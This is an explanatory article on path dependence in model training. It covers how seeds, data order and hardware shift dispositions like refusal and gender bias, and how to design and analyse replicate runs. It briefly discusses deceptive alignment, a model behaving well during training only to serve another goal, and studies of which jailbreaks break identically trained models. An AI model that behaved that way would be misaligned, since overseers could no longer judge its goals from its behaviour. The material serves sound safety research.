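# Measuring path dependence in the dispositions that models learn

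## What path dependence is and why equal accuracy can hide it

In machine learning, path dependence is the degree to which a trained model's behaviour depends on details of its training that the developer did not specify. A neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) usually start at random values, and the training examples arrive in shuffled order, so training the same network twice on the same data produces two different sets of weights. The two models often do equally well on a standard test, but this doesn't show that they behave alike elsewhere, for instance in which requests they refuse.

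McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that models with nearly the same test accuracy can generalize very differently. They took BERT, a language model that Google had trained to fill in missing words, and trained 100 copies of it further on a dataset of sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in how the examples were grouped into batches, as *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) notes. On ordinary test pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs in which the subject and object trade places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged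 from 0.0% to 66.2%.

### Terms and training stages

A *recipe* is everything that a developer specifies about training: the data, the network architecture, the objective that training optimises, and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each update). A *run* is one execution of a recipe, and it yields one trained model. A *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, usually the starting weights and the *data order*, which is the sequence in which a fixed set of examples arrives. Developers normally shuffle the data, but an order they choose deliberately, such as one that puts the safety examples last, is called a *curriculum*. A *disposition* is a stable tendency in how a model behaves across many situations, such as refusing dangerous requests, flattering the user or pursuing some goal. Most benchmarks measure a different property, accuracy, which is how often the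 model's answers are correct.

Training a large language model starts with *pretraining*, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus. The resulting *base model* continues text but doesn't yet behave like an assistant. *Post-training* then shapes its behaviour. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce examples of good responses. *Preference optimization* uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Low-rank fine-tuning, or *LoRA*, lets post-training use fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training only a small set of added matrices, which is useful for experiments that need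 many runs.

Path dependence in the strict sense concerns training runs that use the same data but differ in seed or data order. If a developer deletes all the refusal examples and the new model refuses less, that is not path dependence, because the recipe has changed and the result is predictable from the change. The distinction is somewhat less clear in reinforcement learning, where the recipe fixes the prompts and the reward but the model generates the responses it learns from, so two seeds soon lead to different training data. It seems right to count this as path dependence too, because the developer specified neither set of data.

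In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post for alignment researchers, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) use the term more broadly. Their definition also includes the effects of small changes to the setup, as when two laboratories follow much the same approach with different implementation details. They list variance across seeds as one of several aspects of path dependence. They also distinguish consistency over time, which is how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one, from consistency between runs, which is how well one finished run predicts another. Comparing finished runs measures only consistency between runs. They leave open whether a training process that scores low on consistency between runs tends to score high on consistency over time.

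A dispute in the comments under the post bears on what such a comparison can settle. One commenter described a toy network, two layers deep and 500 neurons wide, trained with a penalty that pushes its weights towards zero for only roughly the first 100 steps. It arrives at a different decision boundary than it would without the penalty, and that boundary persists for at least 5,000 steps. The commenter argued that nearly all random starts (all but one in 10<sup>15</sup>, in the example given) might lead to the same end state, and a simple early intervention could still select the rare alternative. The person who replied accepted this but would not call it path dependence, because the path hardly matters across the seeds that training actually draws. That is right by the strict definition, since the temporary penalty changes the training recipe. But the example shows that agreement across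 seeds is much weaker evidence about what a deliberate intervention could do than about what another seed would do.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of how equally accurate models can behave differently. Let $P$ be the distribution that the training data come from, and let $R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$ be the average loss of a model $f$ on fresh examples from $P$. Developers check that this loss is low by testing on held-out examples. Let $\mathcal{F}^*$ be the set of models whose loss is about as low as possible. A training pipeline is *underspecified* when it could return many different members of $\mathcal{F}^*$. If those members disagree on inputs unlike the training data, a developer can't choose between them by held-out accuracy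 alone, and an arbitrary detail such as the seed determines which one the pipeline returns.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a textbook epidemic model, with no neural network. Infections at first grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average length of an infection. Early case counts determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day, for example, fits a transmission rate of 0.3 with ten-day infections, but also a rate of 0.7 with two-day infections. The model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the ten-day case, and about 5% in the two-day case. Which pair a fitting procedure returns depends on where it starts its search. The peaks predicted by their fits differed by orders of magnitude.

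On this account, repeated runs can also show whether the data caused a failure. Skin-cancer classifiers have relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks carry information about the diagnosis, so any model that minimises loss on such images will use them. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and it should appear in every run of the recipe. If a defect appears in only some runs, the data must not have determined whether the model would learn it.

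Their experiment on gender stereotypes shows this in language models. The team pretrained a 340-million-parameter version of BERT five times on the same text from Wikipedia and books, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each base model 20 times per task, again changing only the seed, which gave 100 models per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are, and the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The other was to identify which noun a pronoun refers to, with accuracy from 0.960 to 0.965.

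Next the team measured how strongly the models link professions with gender, which neither task requires. They had each model compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", took the difference between the two similarity scores, and repeated this for other professions. A model that doesn't make this link gives differences near zero. The team then correlated the differences with the share of women in each profession in the United States, and the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models. An equivalent measure for pronouns ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found values from 0.31 to 0.55 among different types of pronoun systems, so changing the random seed within one training setup changed the bias about as much as switching to a different type of system.

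Accuracy barely predicted which models had the stronger bias. The rank correlation between the two was 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns, and neither clearly differs from zero. Models that shared a pretraining run also tended to resemble each other, most visibly on pronouns, so the 20 fine-tunings had not removed the effect of the pretraining seed. The estimated size of that effect is rough, because there were only five pretraining runs and D'Amour and colleagues doubt that the assumptions of their variance test hold. Still, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports the same pattern in modern chat models, where the prompts that get past a model's refusals depend on its pretraining run.

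D'Amour and colleagues concluded that a stress test, meaning a test on inputs built to probe one specific behaviour, describes only the checkpoint (saved set of weights) it was run on, so a claim about an architecture or a learning algorithm requires testing models trained with several seeds. The same applies to any test of disposition. They add that their method is conservative because reseeding explores only a small part of $\mathcal{F}^*$, so even a behaviour that is stable across seeds may not be determined by the data.

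### Predictions about high and low path dependence

Alignment researchers took up the question mainly because of one scenario. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), the transcript of a talk, considers a model that behaves well during training only as a means to some other goal. During training, nobody could tell it from a model with good goals by its behaviour, so this is underspecification with very high stakes. Which of the two models training produces would then depend on its *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a training process to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Hubinger analyses the scenario under two accounts of those biases.

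When path dependence is high, what a network learns early shapes everything it learns later. Hebbar and Hubinger suggest some mechanisms. Once an early feature handles part of the task, little error remains there for training to correct, so there is little pressure to build a different feature for the same job. Training may learn a complicated feature whose parts are useless on their own along some paths but not others. There may also be distinct ways of dividing up the task, each stable once training has settled into it. Hubinger cites as evidence the 100 BERT runs and reinforcement learning, where repeated runs of an identical setup sometimes produce a competent agent and sometimes one that has learned almost nothing.

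When path dependence is low, similar training processes converge on essentially the same solution, whatever happened along the way. One piece of evidence is *grokking*, in which a network trained on an arithmetic task does badly on new problems for a very long time and then learns the exact algorithm, apparently regardless of what it had been doing before. Hubinger also cites Mingard and colleagues, who compared the probability that gradient descent reaches a given model with the probability of finding the same model by drawing random weights and keeping only draws that perform well. The two probabilities were similar, which suggests that the route taken by gradient descent has little effect on which model results. A footnote in Hebbar and Hubinger's post expresses disbelief in most of the qualitative conclusions that people draw from this work. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher,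 added in the comments that language models of many sizes form the same component for copying repeated text at around the same point in training.

Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence in the talk, and the joint post is mostly neutral. One commenter was ready to bet that most current architectures have basically none. Another expected "low path-dependence for loss, moderate-to-high for specific representations and behaviours", and cited the BERT runs. The second prediction fits D'Amour's numbers best. It also implies that the evidence for low path dependence is partly irrelevant to dispositions, because grokking tasks have one correct algorithm to converge on, while an assistant's training data doesn't determine one correct amount of flattery.

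Hebbar and Hubinger ask whether runs that differ are spread along a spectrum or fall into a few distinct clusters. If they form clusters, an average over runs describes them badly. The BERT runs look more like clusters. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, one group used syntax with fair success on a set of sentence pairs with heavy word overlap, while the other used a strategy close to ignoring word order and failed catastrophically. The split can be even cleaner in small models trained on data that two rules fit equally well. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), such runs score 100% or 0% on new inputs, depending on which rule they learned.

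Robert Kirk, another alignment researcher, objected that there is probably no single answer for all of machine learning, since some training processes will be more path-dependent than others, and Hubinger agreed. Later guesses treated each stage of training separately, and the most common was that pretraining is less path-dependent than reinforcement learning. The pretraining corpus is the same whatever the model does, but in reinforcement learning the model's behaviour affects the data it trains on next. A commenter on the 2022 post expected this feedback loop to be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety. For example, if the first few answers to earn a high reward happen to open with praise for the question, training makes such openings more common. More of the next batch of rewarded answers then have them too, and the model can develop a habit that began by chance. A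 run with a different seed could develop a different habit.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) has since provided evidence on the pretraining half of that guess. It measured how far models with different seeds disagree about the next token (a word or piece of a word). After an initial uniform phase, disagreement falls sharply, rises sharply, and then slowly falls again. This last fall is faster in larger models and never happens in the smaller ones. The result favours low path dependence in pretraining large models, at least for text prediction. But models converged less on rare words and content words than on frequent words and function words, and a disposition could plausibly depend on a few such words. Individual runs can also be exceptions. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes repeated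 pretraining of small open models as broadly stable with identifiable outliers.

*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* (Kirk, 2023) makes the most specific prediction. Kirk calls a training process path-independent if it reaches roughly the same outcome regardless of initialisation and data order. He guesses that fine-tuning is close to path-independent when the base model was pretrained nearly to convergence, the point at which further training would barely improve it. He bases this on a comparison of BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained for much longer on more data. Two models have a *linear connection* if every mixture of their weights, along the straight line from one to the other, has a loss as low as theirs. Fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa have this connection, while fine-tuned versions of BERT often lack it, and those that lack it generalise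 differently. Kirk thinks long pretraining makes one set of features stand out as the most useful for the new task, so every fine-tuning run picks up the same set. The largest models of 2023 had seen their data only once and were, he thought, far from convergence, so he expected fine-tuning with different seeds to give them different mechanisms. He expected smaller models trained for longer, such as Meta's LLaMA, to be more consistent across seeds than GPT-3.

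Kirk says he wrote this in about two hours, and one step looks weak. He builds on Lubana, Bigelow, Dick and colleagues (2023), who show that models without a linear connection use dissimilar mechanisms. His argument from RoBERTa to path independence needs the converse, that models with a linear connection use similar mechanisms, which doesn't follow from their result. Even if the converse held for the mechanisms behind a classification task, refusal or flattery might still vary along directions in which the loss hardly changes.

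### What a test of one run can support

Safety testing normally examines one model, and its results hold for that model. But people also apply results from one training run to another when developers retrain to fix a bug, when other laboratories copy a published recipe, and when researchers report that a method makes models safer after training one model with it and one without. If dispositions vary between runs, a clean test of one model gives little assurance about the next one from the same recipe. Matching accuracy doesn't help, because underspecified runs reach similar accuracy even when their dispositions differ.

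*ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on a Turkish language model with 151 million parameters, gives a small example. Three models trained with the released recipe on identical data, but with different random seeds, failed an identity test 3, 9 and 18 times in 50 trials. A developer who had trained only the best of these would have reported a failure rate of 6%, and could have got 36% by running the same code with another seed. The report concludes that two seeds are too few to distinguish the effect of a recipe from chance at this scale, and the project switched to three seeds per round. Larger models may well vary less between seeds.

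High path dependence would have some benefits for safety. Hebbar and Hubinger point out that it makes early checks more useful. If properties persist once they have formed, a developer can examine a model halfway through training, while it is still simpler, and expect the result to hold at the end. Early interventions would also last. However, laboratories might have to copy a safe training procedure very exactly to get the same outcome. Kirk adds that variation between runs lets a developer inspect the finished models and discard the bad ones. If every run of a recipe ends in the same bad disposition, training again with a new seed will not help, and the developer has to change the recipe.

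## Choosing what differs between replicate runs

*Replicate runs* are runs of one recipe that differ only in what the experimenter chooses to vary. That choice limits what the results can show. For example, comparing three models that share a base model and differ only in the order of their fine-tuning examples shows how much that order matters for that base model, but not how the models would have turned out if the base model had come from a different pretraining run.

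### Sources of variation

In pretraining, every weight starts at a random value, but in post-training nearly all the starting weights come from the base model and only newly added parts are random. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT with a new final layer of 2,048 random weights, 0.0006% of the model. LoRA also starts some of its small added matrices at random. Supervised fine-tuning of a chat model often adds no weights, in which case a new seed changes little besides the data order.

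Data order can vary at every stage of training. Some recipes also use *dropout*, which switches off a random subset of the network's units at each training step. Reinforcement learning also samples the model's responses at random, so two runs can diverge at the first batch.

Hardware is another source of variation between runs. GPUs, the chips that do most of the training, add up long lists of numbers in parallel. Each addition rounds its result, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, saw a difference of 0.003% in the output of a single operation. Programmers can't control this variation with a seed and can only switch it off, which reduced the speed of the library that Summers and Dinneen tested by about 15%.

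A curriculum such as "safety data last" is part of the training recipe, because it is a specific order that a developer might choose to adopt. Random shuffles are interchangeable draws from all possible orders, and experimenters compare them to see how much the results vary from draw to draw. To measure the effect of a curriculum, an experimenter needs several random seeds under each curriculum.

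In most code, one seed sets several of these sources at once. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one configuration of a Greek reasoning model with three seeds, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-item benchmark. Each seed set both the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the shuffle, so we can't tell which of the two caused the second model's lower score. We don't need to separate them to estimate how much a retrained model might differ, because retraining would change both, but we do need to if we want to find the cause or decide what a developer would have to hold constant to get the same model again.

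To vary the sources separately, an experimenter can give each one its own random-number generator. If they all share one generator, adding a layer to the network uses up extra random numbers and may also change the shuffle. Summers and Dinneen vary one seed at a time. With hardware nondeterminism switched off, they train 100 models, varying the seed for the starting weights ($S_1 = 1, \dots, 100$) and fixing the seed for the shuffle ($S_2 = 1$). The standard deviation of a score across these models measures the effect of the starting weights.

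They applied this to a small image classifier with about 90% accuracy, and every source had nearly the same effect when varied alone. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points for starting weights, 0.25 for shuffling, 0.23 for random alterations to the images and 0.22 for hardware. If these effects were independent and additive, varying all four together would give about 0.47, but the measured value was 0.26. Varying one source therefore measures the spread it can produce by itself, which may be far more than its share of the total.

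This happens because training amplifies almost any disturbance. Summers and Dinneen changed one weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, held everything else fixed, and got roughly as much variation as from any other source.

### Hardware and same-seed reruns

Hardware nondeterminism constantly introduces disturbances of this size, so runs with identical seeds still produce different models. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) compares 50 runs of an image classifier that shared a seed with 50 runs that had different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was 74% as large in the same-seed group, so that group had a little over half the variance. The effect also occurs in language models with a billion parameters. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, same-seed runs had different weights after a single training step. A full same-seed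 rerun ended 94% as far from the original as a run with a new seed, and the refusals diverged almost as much.

A *same-seed rerun* repeats a run with every seed unchanged, as a control for hardware. If reruns differ much less than runs with new seeds, the seeds matter. If they differ about as much, publishing the seed won't let anyone else reproduce the model's dispositions, and the experimenter can't attribute the differences to the starting weights or the data order. But this doesn't show that the starting weights are unimportant, because any single disturbance may produce the full spread of differences between runs.

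When a project has to mix hardware, each group in the comparison should get the same mix. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), each of two training methods has one run on four GPUs and two runs on two GPUs. If GPU count affects both methods equally, it widens the spread between seeds but cancels out of the difference between the methods. During evaluation, a model's text can depend on the GPU type and on which other prompts the machine processes at the same time, even if the model always outputs its most probable next token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tries to remove this effect. Replicates should therefore use the same evaluation setup, or a difference between two machines could be mistaken for a difference between two runs.

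### Crossed designs

Results from runs that hold the other seeds constant may not apply to other values of those seeds. For example, if all 100 starting points train on the same shuffle of the data, they might rank differently under another shuffle. A *crossed design* avoids this by training each starting point with each shuffle. It shows whether some starting points are better on average, whether some shuffles are, and whether the outcome depends on the combination.

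Dodge and colleagues crossed 25 sets of starting weights for the final layer with 25 data orders, for a total of 625 fine-tuning runs on each of three small tasks. They concluded that the two sources contribute about equally to the variation in results. On the paraphrase recognition task, the standard deviation of the validation score was 0.061 over all runs, and 0.058 or 0.059 on average among runs that shared one of the two seeds, so neither seed accounts for much more than a tenth of the variance by itself. Some starting weights do seem better in general, though. One set came first on two tasks, second on another and third on a fourth.

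In pretraining, the combination can matter even more. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on statements about distances and other geometric relations between cities. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task about angles. The cities in each fine-tuning question were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two groups. Test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the models' pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. This experiment measures generalization rather than a disposition, but few experiments on dispositions have nearly as many pretraining runs.

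Yang and Park took ten of these seeds, paired each seed's starting weights with the other seeds' data orders, and pretrained all 90 new combinations in full. A seed's original score predicted neither how its starting weights did with other orders (correlation −0.12) nor how its order did with other starting weights (0.02). The best new combination scored 0.36, higher than either of the original runs that its weights and order came from. A developer could not have found it by picking good starting weights and a good order separately.

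Both grids have one run per cell, so they can't distinguish a real interaction from hardware nondeterminism, which might make two runs in the same cell differ. Measuring that difference would require same-seed reruns in some of the cells. Crossing also requires each setting to mean the same thing in every row. Data order meets this requirement because any model can train on the same sequence. But different models produce different text from the same random numbers, so a sampling seed in reinforcement learning doesn't meet it.

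Experimenters can cross parts of the recipe in the same way. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination. Comparing the resulting models can show whether a trait follows the base model or the fine-tuning data. It can't measure path dependence in pretraining, because the two base models came from different recipes and each had only one pretraining run.

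### Branches from a shared checkpoint

A *branching design* trains one model up to some step, copies it, and continues the copies with different seeds. Repeating this from later and later steps shows when an outcome becomes settled. The design also takes less compute than training every run from the start, because the branches share the early training. However, it can't show what would have happened if the shared part had gone differently.

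Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, used a strict version. They trained an image classifier to step $t$, made two copies, and added a small perturbation to the weights of one. Both copies then continued on the same batches in the same order, with all other randomness removed, so any later difference came from the perturbation. To compare the finished networks, with weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$, they used the *loss barrier*, the largest rise in the loss $\ell$ along the straight line between them:

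$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\; \ell(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta').$$

A barrier near zero means the two networks are linearly connected, as Kirk's argument assumed. When Kwok and colleagues changed a single weight at the start of training, they reliably found large barriers. The same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when applied only 0.5% of the way through training.

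Summers and Dinneen trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs (passes through the data), let them vary only after that, and found almost as much variation in final accuracy as when runs varied from the start. This looks like the opposite of what Kwok and colleagues found, but Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network only once, whereas the disturbances in Summers and Dinneen's runs continued to the end, as they do in an ordinary rerun. An early checkpoint may therefore be robust to one small change and still leave much of the outcome undetermined.

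Fine-tuning from a pretrained network was generally far more stable than training from scratch, but longer pretraining did not always help. On two of the language tasks Kwok and colleagues tried with BERT, the barriers were largest when fine-tuning started from the most heavily pretrained checkpoint. OLMo models fine-tuned on maths problems also became less stable with more pretraining. These results count against Kirk's guess that fine-tuning becomes nearly path-independent as pretraining approaches convergence. However, barriers are a property of the weights and the loss, and Kwok and colleagues did not measure dispositions.

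### Nested designs and variance components

Most questions about the dispositions of chat models involve two stages of training, and a *nested design* suits them. The experimenter pretrains several base models from one recipe and post-trains each with several seeds. The scores show how much variation arises at each stage. The 150-model refusal study uses this design, with three pretraining runs per data recipe and two post-training seeds for each run.

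The usual model for such data is a sum of effects. Let $y_{rjkm}$ be the $m$-th measurement of a disposition in the model that comes from recipe $r$, pretraining run $j$ and post-training seed $k$. Then

$$y_{rjkm} = \mu + \alpha_r + P_{rj} + S_{rjk} + \varepsilon_{rjkm}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_r$ is the effect of the recipe, $P_{rj}$ is the effect of the pretraining run, $S_{rjk}$ is the effect of the post-training seed, and $\varepsilon_{rjkm}$ is measurement noise. The last three are random with mean zero, and their variances $\sigma_P^2$, $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are the *variance components*. $P$ includes everything that can differ between two pretraining runs, so a nested design doesn't separate the effects of starting weights, data order and hardware.

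Suppose that three base models from one recipe, each post-trained with two seeds, refuse a fixed set of harmful requests at these invented rates:

| Base model | Post-training seed 1 | Post-training seed 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 62% | 61% |
| B | 50% | 52% | 51% |
| C | 70% | 68% | 69% |

The two rates within each base model differ by 2 points, so their sample variance is 2. If measurement noise is negligible, this is the estimate of $\sigma_S^2$. The three base-model means have a variance of 81.3. Each mean averages only two seeds, so post-training contributes $2/2 = 1$ to that variance, which leaves about 80 for $\sigma_P^2$. By these estimates, about 98% of the variance between models arises in pretraining.

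A laboratory that had only base model A would miss nearly all of it. If it post-trained A with six seeds, the refusal rates would cluster around 61% with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the recipe would look very consistent. But the standard deviation for a model trained from scratch is $\sqrt{80+2}$, or about 9 points. More post-training seeds wouldn't reveal this, because all of them share the same value of $P$. With $J$ base models and $K$ seeds under each, the variance of the estimated recipe mean is

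$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{JK}.$$

Six models from one base model give a standard error of 9.0 points, and six models from three base models give 5.2. Six base models with one seed each would give 3.7, but the data would not show how much of the variation came from each of the two stages.

Noise may not be negligible. A refusal rate of 60% measured from 1,200 independent responses has a sampling variance of $60 \times 40 / 1{,}200 = 2$ squared percentage points. Such sampling noise could account for the whole apparent effect of the post-training seed in the table, and the experimenter would have to measure each model more than once to find out.

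With a single recipe, the data also can't separate $\alpha_r$ from $\mu$. To compare two post-training recipes, it is usually best to apply both to every base model. $P$ then cancels out of the difference, unless the better recipe depends on the base model.

Yang and Park applied this kind of decomposition to real runs. They chose 43 pretraining runs at random, fine-tuned each with ten seeds, and attributed 74% of the variance to the pretraining run. In an earlier set of seven runs, picked to cover the range from bad to excellent, that share was 90%. Choosing base models because they differ inflates the between-run share, so base models should be a random sample.

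The seven runs also show that post-training seeds matter more for some base models than for others, whereas the variance model assumes they matter equally for all. Across fourteen fine-tuning seeds, accuracy varied by at most 0.05 for the two worst runs and by 0.17 to 0.21 for three runs near the borderline of generalizing. A single value of $\sigma_S^2$ averages over such cases and would understate the risk for a base model near a threshold. Plotting every run is a simple way to check for such differences.

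### Matching runs by step and by loss

Experimenters usually compare runs after the same number of steps. But seeds also affect how fast a model learns, so a slow run can look like one that has reached a different outcome. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trained 40 small transformers on modular addition, a task that produces grokking, and grouped the runs by the path that training took. On average, the fastest group took about 1,800 epochs to generalize, the largest group about 2,950, and the slowest about 5,450. At epoch 3,500, a typical fast run had learned the rule and a typical slow run had only memorised its training problems, but both eventually learned the rule. Models that become misaligned after narrow fine-tuning can also do so at different steps.

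The remedy is to compare the runs at matched loss as well. Yang and Park took 266 of their pretraining runs and fine-tuned each from the point where its loss on held-out text first reached 0.960, within 0.005. The runs took between 230,000 and 656,000 steps to reach that loss. Accuracy on the mixed questions still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and a run's accuracy at matched loss had a correlation of 0.84 with its accuracy at the end of pretraining. Speed therefore explains little of the variation in their experiment, although runs that reached the target loss sooner did somewhat better.

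If a difference between two runs disappears at matched loss, one run probably just learned more slowly. If it remains under both comparisons, the runs have more likely learned different things. Neither comparison is enough alone, because models at matched loss have had different amounts of training and may be at different points in the learning-rate decay. The choice of loss matters too. In the grokking runs, the training loss was near zero while the models were still only memorising, so matching on it would have paired memorisers with models that had learned the rule. Held-out loss avoids this. For reinforcement learning, the mean reward on a fixed set of prompts can serve the same purpose.

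### Fixing prompts, metrics and exclusions in advance

In a replicate study, a researcher who chooses which runs to include and what to measure after seeing the results can make the same recipe look unstable or perfectly consistent. For example, the accuracy scores of the three Greek runs span 7.7 points, but only 0.2 without the low run, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe as more like an occasional failure than ordinary jitter. If the metric is instead the language the model reasons in, there is no spread, because the model reasoned in Greek in all three.

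If two models answer thousands of prompts and the researcher reports the 50 on which they differ most, part of the reported difference is due to chance and would shrink if the models answered again. The researcher should fix the prompt set before training, or use half of the responses to select prompts and report results from the other half.

Rules for excluding runs should not depend on the disposition under study. A study can reasonably drop any run whose final training loss is above a stated value, provided that it reports how many runs it dropped. Some of Dodge and colleagues' fine-tuning runs diverged and did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. No developer would release such a model, so a study of released models can leave those runs out. A run that trains normally but produces a model that refuses very little has to stay in, because a developer who tests only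 accuracy might well release that model.

Writing the rules down first also lets readers see when a study departs from them and judge its reasons. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* required its rebuilt pretraining to track the original run to within 1%. It measured a gap of up to 4.7% and went ahead for reasons it calls partly post hoc.

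## Separating differences between runs from measurement noise

The variance model for nested designs includes a noise term, $\varepsilon$, because experimenters can only estimate a model's disposition by averaging labels on a sample of text. Two runs with the same disposition will usually get different averages. Before concluding anything about path dependence, experimenters have to work out how much spread this noise would produce by itself.

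### From prompts to a score

To measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, an experimenter usually chooses a set of prompts, samples several responses to each, has a *judge* (another model or a classifier) label every response as compliance or refusal, and averages the labels. Each step can introduce an error.

Any set of prompts is a small sample of the requests people might send, and a different sample would give a different average score. If every run answers the same prompts, an unusually provocative set raises all the scores together, so most of this error cancels out when runs are compared. Some remains because one run may happen to be weak on these particular prompts.

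A chat model normally picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. The resulting variation in the score is *sampling noise*, and it shrinks as the number of responses grows.

The judge mislabels some responses. Random mistakes act like extra sampling noise and average out over many responses. But if the judge mistakes a certain style of refusal for compliance, it will repeat the error whenever that style appears, and collecting more responses won't correct it.

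Averaging introduces another error if the experimenter keeps only the prompts that gave striking answers. If a model complies 10% of the time on each of 1,000 prompts, and the experimenter samples ten responses per prompt, about 70 prompts will show three or more compliances by chance. The measured compliance rate on those 70 would be at least 30%, but fresh responses would bring it back to about 10%. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* therefore uses half of a model's responses to find the tenth of prompts that work best against it, and the other half to score the model on those prompts.

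### Subtracting the noise

Let $\theta_j$ be the true score of run $j$, meaning the average it would get on these prompts, with this judge, from an unlimited number of responses. The observed score is $y_j = \theta_j + e_j$. If the error $e_j$ is unrelated to the true score, the variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \operatorname{Var}(\theta) + \operatorname{Var}(e).$$

$\operatorname{Var}(\theta)$ is the *between-run variance*, and an experimenter can estimate it by subtracting the measurement variance from the observed variance. For example, a 20% rate from 100 independent responses has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 100}$, or 4 points. If the scores of replicate runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimated between-run variance is $5^2 - 4^2 = 9$, which gives a between-run standard deviation of about 3 points. Attributing all 5 points to differences between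 runs would overstate the between-run variance almost threefold.

The estimate is rough when there are few runs. In this example, five runs with identical dispositions would show a spread of 5 points or more about 18% of the time, and the subtraction can give a negative number. Without the subtraction, though, it is hard to interpret reports that harmfulness scores shift with the random seed used in benign fine-tuning. Some apparent differences between runs shrank when researchers collected more responses.

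The 4 points are an upper limit if every run answers the same fixed prompts. Let $p_i$ be the model's compliance rate on prompt $i$, and take one response to each of $n$ prompts. Each response is a coin flip with its own bias, so the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i) \;=\; \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n} - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{n},$$

where $\bar p$ is the mean rate and $\operatorname{Var}(p_i)$ is the variance of the rates across prompts. The first term on the right is the binomial figure, and the second can only reduce it. If a model complies half the time on 40 prompts and never on the other 60, its mean rate is 20% but its standard error is only 3.2 points, which would leave 3.9 points for the runs in the example above. If it always complies on 20 prompts and never on 80, there is no sampling noise at all. Subtracting the binomial figure therefore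 tends to understate the differences between runs. The limit no longer holds if each run gets its own random prompts with several responses to each, because the choice of prompts then adds noise too.

The experimenter can also measure the noise directly by testing the same model twice. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, did this with networks that control a robot arm. Each test was ten attempts to put a ball in a basket, from ten fixed starting layouts. When Cowling retested the same network, its score changed by 2 successes on average. For one type of network, SmolVLA, four training seeds scored 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10 at one training-set size. The variance of these scores is about 8.3, compared with about 2.5 for independent attempts at the pooled success rate, so most of the spread seems to come from the seeds. For two other types, the seeds differed no more than chance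 allows, although Cowling notes that so few attempts could reveal only large differences.

Retesting can also reveal noise that the binomial formula leaves out. One network scored 7 out of 10, then 2 out of 10 six days later. The drop may be due to chance, but conditions in the room may also have changed. For a language model, the equivalent would be a change in the evaluation software or in a judge model that a company hosts and updates.

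### Refusal under repeated sampling

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often one model responds inconsistently to the same harmful request. The study sampled responses to 876 harmful prompts from four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. *Temperature* controls how random the choice of tokens is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. A prompt *flips* if its responses don't all get the same label.

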